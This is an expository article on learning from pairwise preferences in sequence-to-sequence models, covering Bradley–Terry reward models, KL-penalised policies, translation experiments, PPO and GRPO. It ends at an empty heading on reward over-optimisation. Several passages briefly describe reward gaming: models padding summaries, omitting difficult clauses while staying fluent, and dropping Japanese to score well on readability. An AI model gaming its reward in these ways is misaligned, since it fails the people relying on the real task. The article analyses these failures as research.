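# Learning from preferences in sequence-to-sequence models, and the limits of a single reward function

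## Preference feedback and the assumption of a single reward

A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence of text and produces another, as when it translates a German sentence into English, summarises a report or answers a question. Developers usually train such a model first on examples of good outputs, then on people's judgements of its own outputs. Many of these judgements are comparisons, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one.

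The standard way to learn from comparisons is to estimate a reward function, which gives every output a single number, and then train the model toward outputs with high numbers. Lambert (2026) credits the release of ChatGPT with making this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, widely known. The method makes a strong assumption that one number per output can represent people's preferences. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers reproduces their choices.

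### A policy over whole outputs

The model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the input x and on the tokens already in place. The probability of the whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) × π(t₂|x, t₁) × π(t₃|x, t₁, t₂) × …

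If a model assigns the four words of "The train is late" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25, each given the words before it, the probability of the sentence is their product, about 0.16. A translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens has 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020, *Learning from Human Feedback*). People can judge only a tiny fraction of these, so any method of learning from their judgements has to generalise from a few outputs to the rest.

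Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for a given input. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before preference training. To measure how far training has moved the policy, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of new to old probability over outputs that the new policy produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all outputs y

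Suppose the reference policy gives two translations a probability of 50% each. If training leaves these probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0. If it shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and at 99% and 1% it is 0.64.

The divergence matters because the reward is only an estimate, and a policy that moves far from familiar text can produce poor outputs that still get high rewards. Trainers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In *RainbowPO* (2024), the penalty on each output is a constant β times the log-ratio in the formula above. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

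### References, ratings and comparisons

A trainer can teach a model about the German sentence "Der Zug hat Verspätung" (literally "the train has delay") in three ways.

If a professional translator writes "The train is delayed" as the reference translation, training raises the probability of exactly that sentence. It does not reward "The train is late", which would have been just as good.

The model can also produce a translation, such as "The train has delay", for a reader to rate. If the reader gives it 2 out of 5, mapping the 1-to-5 scale linearly onto the range from 0 to 1 gives a reward of 0.25. Researchers call this bandit feedback, meaning that the learner receives a score for its own output but no correct answer. Kreutzer and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect more from users of a commercial translation service or chatbot, who see one output and won't grade ten others.

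Finally, a judge can compare "The train is late" with "The train has delay" and pick the first. This is preference feedback. It ranks the outputs but doesn't measure how good either one is, so the winner may still be a bad translation. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. What the reward captures therefore depends heavily on where the rejected outputs came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if they are all obviously bad, the reward may pick up coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle ones about truthfulness.

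Comparisons are appealing when references cost too much. A reference translation needs a trained translator, and Lambert thinks telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons also suit tasks with no single correct answer. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), absolute scores for summaries are hard to collect because the quality of a summary depends on its coherence, its faithfulness to the source and its brevity.

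Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, claim more generally that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score. This is plausible but does not always hold. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested it in translation, with 16 people rating outputs on a 5-point scale and 14 people comparing them in pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between judges was 0.51 for the ratings and 0.39 for the comparisons, which had been only 0.24 before any filtering. The size of the gap is uncertain because the ratings were filtered by dropping inconsistent raters and the comparisons by dropping contentious items.

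Kreutzer and colleagues give two advantages of ratings over pairwise comparisons. Researchers can correct for a rater who scores everything harshly, and a rating records how good an output is rather than only whether it is better than another. Pairs are also very hard to judge when the two outputs differ by a word or two.

Ratings are easy to convert into comparisons, but the conversion loses some information, so the original ratings can't be recovered from the pairs. *Remedy* (2025), a system for scoring translations, starts from human ratings and pairs a higher-rated translation with a lower-rated one. It sets a threshold of 25 points on the 100-point scale and treats translations separated by less than that as equal in quality.

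### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to numbers, a trainer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each output y has a reward r(y), and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ depends only on the difference:

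P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, "The train is delayed" might have a reward of 2, "The train is late" a reward of 1 and "The train has delay" a reward of 0. When two rewards differ by 1, the sentence with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%, and equal rewards give 50%.

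Adding 100 to all three rewards changes none of these probabilities, because the differences stay the same. The constant can also vary from one input to the next, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. A reward of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and comparisons within each input do not show whether a translation with reward 3 is better than a summary with reward 1.

Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own probability. The Bradley–Terry model determines all 45 probabilities from nine numbers. For n outputs, Fang and colleagues count n − 1 free parameters, compared with n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities. Using fewer parameters lets a trainer predict the results of comparisons that no one has made, but it also limits what the model can represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex process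 and does not claim that human values are literally scalar. On that reading, the question is how good the approximation is and where it fails.

### Inferring a reward and maximising it

Reward-based preference learning has two steps. The trainer infers a single reward for each output from the comparisons, then adjusts the policy to maximize its expected reward, usually with a KL penalty. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes the same two steps and adds that practitioners usually alternate between them, gathering new judgements on each new version of the model.

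This definition covers any method that relies on a single reward number, wherever that number appears in the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward network, but it still counts as reward-based because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes, its formula contains an implicit reward difference. A method that reads two outputs together can also be reward-based. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a network that takes both outputs at once and whose target is the difference between two rewards.

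Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that maximising the reward can conflict with winning comparisons even where Bradley–Terry describes the preferences exactly. For example, suppose output A has a reward 10 above B's, and C has a reward 2 below B's. A policy that produces A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time has an average reward 1.6 above that of a policy that always produces B. Yet it beats B in only 38% of comparisons, because however large A's lead is, A can win only the 30% of comparisons in which it appears. The conflict disappears if the policy is free to produce A every time, since under Bradley–Terry the output with the highest reward beats every other output more often than not. It can return when a KL penalty or a limited model keeps the policy from doing so.

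### Three ways to fall short

Critics who write that a reward cannot capture human preferences may have any of three claims in mind:

1. No reward can put the outputs in the order that majorities choose.
2. A reward gets the order right, but the probabilities it implies are wrong.
3. A reward fits the average judgement, but it keeps no record of who disagreed or how strongly.

They call for different evidence and different remedies, and an argument for one is often no argument for another.

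A reward function ranks outputs from highest to lowest, so it cannot represent majority choices that form a cycle, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as the decisive disadvantage of modelling comparisons through reward differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that a cycle can arise in one person's choices when different qualities of the outputs dominate different comparisons. Munos and colleagues note that a cycle can also arise in a group even if each member's preferences are consistent.

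Ordinary training data would not reveal cycles in preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry formula. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, used it to rank 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, a given output typically appears in only one comparison. A cycle needs at least three outputs that judges have compared with one another, so data in which each output appears once cannot contain one. A single reward function can therefore score every winner in such data above its loser, but this is no evidence that cycles are rare.

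The Bradley–Terry model can give the wrong probabilities even when judges rank the options consistently. Suppose judges prefer the best of the three translations to the middle one 73% of the time, the middle one to the worst 73% of the time, and the best to the worst 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry cannot fit all three figures, because the first two imply 88% for the third.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact test for whether a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce a set of comparisons exactly. The log odds of the comparisons, log[P/(1 − P)], must sum to zero around every closed loop of outputs. Here the loop from best to middle to worst and back sums to 1 + 1 − 1.1 = 0.9, so no exact Bradley–Terry reward exists.

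Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model anyway produces a compromise, which minimises the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, averaged over the pairs in the data. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward predicts about 67%, 67% and 81%. All three predictions are wrong, although the reward still gets the order right. The same judges would yield a different reward if the mix of pairs changed.

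Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward need only rank outputs correctly, because it is used to identify the good response, so any transformation that preserves the order will work. They are right about choosing the best of several finished outputs. Their argument is weaker for training under a KL penalty, which balances reward against the policy's distance from the reference policy, so the size of a reward gap affects how far the policy moves.

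Even an exact fit to a single reward is limited evidence of what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds whenever the winning and losing outputs for an input come from two independent sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. Such data would fit because of how they were constructed, whatever people's preferences are like. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual liking for familiar formats or concise answers can also fit a reward perfectly without being what the judges would favour on reflection.

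A single reward can hide disagreement between judges. Suppose that 60% of judgements favour A over B. Every judge might be nearly indifferent and choose A six times in ten, or six judges in ten might always choose A while the other four always choose B. Bradley–Terry assigns the same reward difference, 0.41, in both cases, which gives the correct order and exactly the right probability.

In the derivation that Sun and colleagues spell out, each output has one true utility, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias that behaves like random noise. This derivation therefore treats a lasting disagreement between two groups with opposite tastes as measurement error. Information about the strength of a preference can also be lost. Lambert describes early projects that had judges rate on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, then reduced the rating to a win or loss before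 training the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that pooling many evaluators' judgments yields a score that reflects one particular rule for combining them, not a neutral "human preference".

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that binary comparisons cannot identify the hidden types of annotator behind them, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary, so collecting more pairs may not help. Fang and colleagues call mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, with one model per group of judges, "notoriously difficult to analyze".

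Critics sometimes conflate the claims. Munos and colleagues illustrate the neglect of diverse tastes with a population whose majority choices also form a cycle, so their example cannot show what a reward loses when the majority order is consistent. They propose a preference model instead, which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one output to another. It can represent a cycle, and it can give 75% where Bradley–Terry gives 88%. But it returns the same 60% for the divided judges and the indifferent ones.

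## Machine translation experiments with ratings and comparisons

Researchers tested ratings against comparisons as feedback for neural translation models several years before chatbots made preference training well known. Translation suited these tests because large collections of professionally translated sentences already existed. An experimenter could simulate a reader's feedback by hiding the reference translation from the model and scoring the model's output against it. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) did this for both ratings and comparisons. "Structured prediction" here means predicting a whole sentence.

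### Learning from one score at a time

Training proceeds in rounds. The model receives a source sentence, samples one translation from its own distribution, gets a score for it and adjusts its parameters, written θ. The aim is to minimise the expected loss, where the loss Δ(y) is the negative of the score:

L(θ) = E[Δ(y)], with y sampled from π_θ(y|x)

Computing this average exactly would mean scoring every possible translation. The score-function gradient avoids that. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected loss is also an average over the model's own samples:

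∇L(θ) = E[Δ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

One sampled translation and its score therefore give an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters. The trainer doesn't need a reference translation or an explanation of how the reader arrived at the score.

Suppose a model can produce only "The train is late", which scores 0.8, and "The train has delay", which scores 0.4. A single parameter s sets the probability of the first sentence to σ(s), so at s = 0 each has a probability of 50%. If the model samples the first sentence, the estimated gradient of the expected score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which raises s. If it samples the second, the estimate is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, which lowers s. The average of the two estimates, 0.1, is the correct gradient, but half of the individual updates make the worse translation more likely.

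Subtracting the average of past scores removes much of this noise. With an average of 0.6, the two scores become +0.2 and −0.2, and either sample now produces an update of +0.1. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this average-reward baseline and got their best results with it. The baseline makes a rating partly comparative, since an output now counts as good only if it scores above the model's past average.

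### Replacing the score with a comparison

The pairwise objective has the same form, but the loss now belongs to a pair of translations:

L(θ) = E[Δ(⟨y₁, y₂⟩)], with the pair sampled with probability π⁺(y₁|x) · π⁻(y₂|x)

Here π⁺ is the model's usual distribution and π⁻ reverses its ranking of the candidate words. If three words have internal scores of 2, 1 and 0, π⁺ gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and π⁻ gives them 9%, 24% and 67%. The feedback on a pair of translations is either binary (which one is better) or continuous (the difference between their scores). The update multiplies this feedback by the sum of the two log-probability gradients.

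Sampling the whole second translation from π⁻ produces gibberish, because in a vocabulary of 30,000 words the reversed ranking favours words unrelated to the source. Kreutzer and colleagues instead pick one position at random, sample that word from π⁻, and sample all the others from π⁺. The algorithm conditions every word on the model's most probable translation up to that point, so later words do not adapt to the one sampled from π⁻. The second translation stays fairly fluent but contains one word to which the model assigns low probability. A judge who rejects it may often be confirming the model's existing ranking, which could limit how much the model learns from each pair.

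### Results with simulated feedback

The experiments adapted a French–English model, trained on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, to news commentary and TED talks. The simulated reader scored each translation by its overlap with the hidden reference.

The final test used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the reference is "The train is delayed", the translation "The train is late" matches three of its four words and two of its three adjacent word pairs. The translation is just as good but loses points, so BLEU is a crude measure of quality. In these experiments, BLEU also closely resembled the score the model had trained on.

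| Feedback | BLEU gain on news | BLEU gain on TED talks | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 2.33 to 2.89 | 4.18 to 5.18 | 317,000 to 1.1 million |
| Numerical, with average-reward baseline | 3.47 to 4.08 | 5.85 to 5.89 | 531,000 to 755,000 |
| Pairwise | 1.40 to 1.79 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 8,000 to 69,000 |

The largest gain on news was 4.08 points, about two-thirds of what the same model gained by training on the reference translations. The model lost about 2 points on parliamentary text, its original domain, compared with more than 4 when it trained on references.

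Pairwise feedback did much worse, and its gains on TED talks were not statistically significant. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer iterations, which they attribute to less noise in the updates, since errors from the two halves of a pair can partly cancel. The shorter runs are a real advantage on news, but on TED talks they may only mean that the model stopped improving early. The pairwise runs on TED talks also used steps 100 times smaller than the numerical runs, the size that had worked best in tuning. Afterwards the models scored almost the same on parliamentary text as before, so they had apparently hardly changed.

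The table overstates the advantage of ratings because the pairwise runs had no average-reward baseline. The first row gives a fairer comparison, and ratings still do better there on both kinds of text. That comparison also depends on the one-word method of making the second translation, and the model might have learned more from a pair of independently written translations.

These results cannot show whether a single reward function fits people's preferences. The simulated reader compared two translations by their hidden scores, so its choices could never form a cycle, and a single reward function, the hidden score, fitted all of them.

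### Results with human judges

Unlike simulated readers, people are not perfectly consistent. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* therefore studied the same question with human judges, after an earlier attempt to learn from shoppers' star ratings had failed. It used 400 sentences from German TED talks, each with one English translation from a general model and one from a model adapted to talks. The 16 raters mentioned in the previous section scored all 800 translations, and the other 14 compared them in pairs. None of the raters saw a reference translation.

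Before the filtering described in the previous section, raters agreed with one another about equally well in both groups (Krippendorff's α was 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for comparisons). Standardising the ratings, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their spread, raised agreement to 0.282. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.509) than when rating (0.401), but with so few people this difference could be chance. They also found comparing slightly easier.

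Two networks then learned to estimate a reward, one from ratings and one from comparisons. The first learned to predict the average standardised score. The second learned Bradley–Terry rewards that matched the share of raters who preferred each translation. Each network's ranking of 1,314 new translations was compared with the number of edits needed to turn each one into its reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the network trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons (both are negative in the paper, because more edits mean a worse translation).

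Each network then supplied the rewards for training a translation model by the score-function method, with five sampled translations per sentence. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the rewards learned from ratings and to 27.8 with those learned from comparisons. Training directly on the 800 human ratings, without a network to generalise from them, raised BLEU to 27.5.

These results are evidence against the belief that comparisons are always the better signal. Raters agreed with one another no more when they compared than when they rated, although the belief assumes that people judge more reliably when they compare. Human inconsistency also does not explain why the networks learned less from comparisons. When automatic scores replaced the raters, the correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, and the final BLEU scores were 28.2 and 27.8, so clean feedback did not help the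 comparisons.

Two features of the design probably contributed. First, the same 800 translations yield 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. Second, as the previous section explained, comparing translations of the same sentence leaves the reward for each sentence determined only up to a constant. The ranking test mixes translations of different sentences, so it penalises a Bradley–Terry reward for constants that its training data could not determine. The same problem may affect training of the translation model, because the average reward that the trainer subtracts comes from many different sentences.

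The small amount of data also limits the finding. Both networks ranked translations poorly, possibly because they overfitted, according to the paper. To reduce overfitting, the researchers drew four in five training batches from 90,000 extra translations with automatic scores, so human judgements were a small part of either network's training data. The 400 pairs were also those with the largest differences in automatic score among translations of similar length, which left out many of the close calls that raters find hardest. A difference of 0.3 BLEU in one language pair shows that comparisons are not automatically better when judgements are scarce, but ratings might lose their advantage with a hundred times as many.

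Later work shows that comparisons can train a useful reward model when there are enough of them. In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 180,000 pairs of English–Chinese literary translations. Training against it raised the average quality score from 65.7 to 67.3 out of 100, while DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 63.4. The reward-model run also had BLEU and formatting terms in its reward, so the gain cannot be credited to the pairs alone. One language model scored the drafts that made up the pairs and another graded the final translations, so the results provide little evidence about how people's comparisons would perform.

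The human study offers no evidence about cycles either, because each sentence had only two translations.

### Does the reward cause the improvement?

All of these experiments assume that the model improves because it follows the reward. Leshem Choshen and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2020. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) reports that Choshen's team gave every translation the same reward and found BLEU gains similar to those from a meaningful reward. If this result holds generally, the choice between ratings and comparisons makes no difference, because the model isn't learning from either.

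The result is surprising because a constant reward produces an average update of zero. In the example of the two train sentences, a constant reward of 1 produces an update of +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. But each update makes the sampled translation more likely, and the model samples high-probability translations most often. Choshen and colleagues proposed that training mainly concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, which they called the peakiness effect. They also doubted that reinforcement learning could move a good token from a low rank to a high one.

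Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the tests on German–English translation in two settings. In the first, the model had already trained on the same kind of text (TED talks), and no method gained much more than half a BLEU point; a constant reward only moved BLEU from 34.12 to 34.13. In the second, a model trained on other material had to adapt to TED talks. Its score rose from 20.35 to 22.62 with rewards based on BLEU, and to 24.53 when the trainer subtracted the average reward. A constant reward left the score at 20.35 even though it concentrated the distribution more than any informative reward did, so concentration alone cannot explain the gains.

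They also found that sampling more varied translations moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. The largest improvement, to 27.08, came from a method that scores five translations of each sentence together. It suits automatic scores better than human feedback, because a person would have to judge all five.

The reply is convincing for models that have something to learn, but part of the disagreement remains because Kiegeland and Kreutzer could not reproduce the gains from a constant reward even where the model already knew the material. They accept that improvements over a strong model disappear when the feedback contains little new information, and suggest that this explains the earlier failures.

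Their rewards and their test both used BLEU, so they did not show that noisy human judgements would work equally well. The human study had no constant-reward condition, so it could not settle whether the reward made a difference. But its gains varied widely with the quality of the reward, which would be hard to explain if the reward made no difference. Unlimited automatic scores raised BLEU by 5.5 points, while the networks trained on human judgements raised it by 1.1 and 0.8.

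### Preference pairs from metrics and old corrections

Many recent translation systems are general language models trained on preference pairs that no person has judged. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, found no preference data for English–Slovene translation and thought human annotation would be too slow and expensive. They had two language models translate the same articles and built about 35,000 pairs from the translations. For a little over half of the pairs, they preferred the translation that scored more than 0.05 higher on COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. In the rest, the rejected translation had an obvious fault, such as being in the wrong language, stopping halfway or starting with an unwanted label.

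After training with DPO, the share of Wikipedia articles that the model translated into the wrong language or cut short fell from 13% to 0.8%. Its average COMET score rose from 0.698 to 0.735, but this is weaker evidence because many of the training pairs were also selected using COMET scores. On a public benchmark, the average BLEU score rose only from 27.7 to 28.1.

Preference pairs that come from a metric always fit a single reward, the metric itself. Any harm they do comes from the metric's errors, some of which are systematic. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined translations that omit or invent content. Two leading metrics separated very good translations from very bad ones, but their scores stopped tracking faithfulness when a translation preserved between 30% and 80% of the source's meaning. In that range, fluent translations with missing content often scored highly.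 A model trained on such scores can learn to write fluently while leaving out difficult clauses.

As a remedy, they use a language model to sort translations into four levels of faithfulness, then multiply the metric's score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 accordingly. A fluent translation that scores 90 but omits a clause might fall to 27, below a clumsier but complete one that stays at 80. They also make four pairs from every eight candidates, rather than comparing only the best with the worst as is usual, so that the training data includes translations with partial errors.

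In a blind evaluation of 450 translations, human experts judged 89% of the trained model's outputs fully faithful, up from 73% for the model it started from. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the faithfulness check contributed, because the experts did not evaluate a model trained without it. On an automatic measure, the average share of meaning preserved was 96.1% before training, 97.0% after training without the check, and 97.9% after training with it. The remedy addresses a bad reward but still gives each translation a single number.

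Translation companies also have many human preferences in the form of post-edits, which are translators' corrections to machine output. Each post-edit implies that the corrected version is better than the original. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse corrections of an older Amazon system to improve a newer model. The newer model already translated better than the corrected versions in most respects, though not in following the company's style guide. The corrected versions were therefore poor training targets for the newer model, even though they were better than the original translations.

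On English–Hindi, standard DPO changed the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by −0.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. StalePO lowers the probability of both old translations, the rejected one more than the corrected one, and penalises the model if its own original answer becomes less likely. It also limits how far the distribution can move at each token. StalePO raised the pass rate by 14.9 points according to a model judge and 13.8 according to professional translators. Style and fluency improved, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the model judge and 3.5 according to the translators. On English–Turkish the pass rate rose by 4.6 points, but no humans checked this result.

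The team would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on BLEU. With the post-edits as references, simply imitating the corrections raised BLEU by 8.4 points but the pass rate by only 1.8, while StalePO had the lowest BLEU score of all the methods. This result is a reason to treat small score differences in the 2017 and 2018 experiments with caution, because those experiments relied on BLEU or similar measures.

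### Summed rewards and the wrong language

A trainer who wants translations to be both accurate and easy to read can score each quality separately and add the scores. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO samples several outputs for each input, adds up each output's rewards, and measures how far the total is above or below the group's average. The reward that varies most across outputs then dominates the total.

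When the training signal is the sum of two uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with it is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If the rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are therefore 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training.

In English–Japanese translation, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. A Llama model first learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. Given an English sentence to translate, it returned a simplified English one, which scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened with Chinese, where the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after it, and a model judge preferred the trained model to the original only 33%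 of the time.

MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately before adding them, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. It cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6% and was preferred to the original model in 72% of comparisons. But much of the problem came from the readability score, which did not check the language. When the researchers added a large penalty for non-Chinese text, ordinary GRPO produced only 1.2% of its outputs in the wrong language and won 71.5% of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74% with the same penalty. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be the wrong choice when the goals differ in importance, as safety and style do.

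## How language models are trained on comparisons through a reward

Developers of general language models usually train the model to follow instructions before they fit a reward and maximise it. Many now add training on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert sees preference training as mainly a way to shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. No program can check those, so the result depends on how well the reward model captures what people like.

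### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-trained model, with an extra layer that turns the network's internal state into one number. For each comparison it scores the winning output y_w and the losing output y_l. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the judge's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

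Minimising the total loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, because it finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Pairs scored in the wrong order also influence training the most, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 when the winner trails by 1 and only 0.27 when it leads by 1.

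Suppose ten judges compare "The train is late" with "The train has delay", and eight choose the first. The total loss is lowest when the model gives that choice a probability of 80%, which requires a reward gap of log(8/2), or 1.39. A larger gap would increase the loss because two judges chose the second sentence.

Comparisons determine the rewards for each input only up to an added constant. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that fixing the reward of a single output is enough to make the best-fitting reward unique. In practice, a rough convention is enough. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their rewards so that human-written summaries had an average reward of zero.

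### The best policy under a KL penalty

The trainer now looks for the policy that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π(y|x)

This problem has an exact solution, and the proof takes only a few lines. Writing out the KL divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])

Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

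J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator, added up over all outputs, comes to some number Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The policy affects only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the one best policy.

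The best policy multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The table shows this for three translations.

| Translation | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train is delayed | 2 | 20% | 53% | 80% |
| The train is late | 1 | 30% | 29% | 16% |
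| The train has delay | 0 | 50% | 18% | 4% |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reward function that ranks responses correctly but exaggerates the differences between them therefore moves the policy too far.

### Training with PPO and GRPO

Trainers cannot compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. They approach it by sampling outputs and applying refinements of the score-function method from the translation experiments. The reward model gives one score for a finished output, but the policy chooses one token at a time. The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score can be used to adjust each token's probability. In the simplest version, a good score raises the probability of every token in the output and a bad score lowers them all.

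Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, is more selective:

1. The policy writes an output for each input in a batch, and the reward model scores each one when it is finished.
2. Another network, the value function, estimates after every token what the final score will be.
3. The trainer uses changes in this estimate to work out each token's advantage, meaning how much better or worse things went than expected after that token.
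4. The policy makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, before sampling new outputs.

With a 20% limit, if a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.36 doesn't increase the objective any further in that round. The KL penalty can apply token by token because the log-ratio for an output is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens.

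The value function takes a lot of memory and compute. Stiennon and colleagues made it a separate network as large as the policy, because updates to a shared network partly destroyed the pretrained policy early in training. GRPO, introduced in the previous section, has no value function. It calculates an output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. With that division, four outputs with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token in an output gets the same advantage.

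GRPO compares each output only with others for the same input, which suits a Bradley–Terry reward because the arbitrary constant for each input cancels. But it also divides by the standard deviation, which removes information about the size of the gaps between rewards. For example, rewards of 20, 10, 10 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The formula for π* therefore describes GRPO only loosely.

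### The summarisation experiments of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues were among the first to show how much this procedure could achieve with a large language model. After filtering, their dataset had 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the person who posted it. Paid labellers compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, judging how faithfully each conveyed the post to someone who could not read it.

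Researchers on an earlier project disliked the summaries it produced, even though their labellers liked them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers carefully and checked their work throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. When the researchers controlled for length, labellers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

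The experiment doesn't prove that training on comparisons works better than training on good examples would. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labour, and the team could not afford to buy an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for the imitation model, which instead learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written.

On news articles, which it had not trained on, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But it undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a model can gain reward by padding its summaries.

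The policies trained on Reddit also wrote good summaries of news articles without further training. This seems to hold more widely, since Lambert later reported that preference training generalises across domains far better than imitation does.

### Optimising a reward model too far

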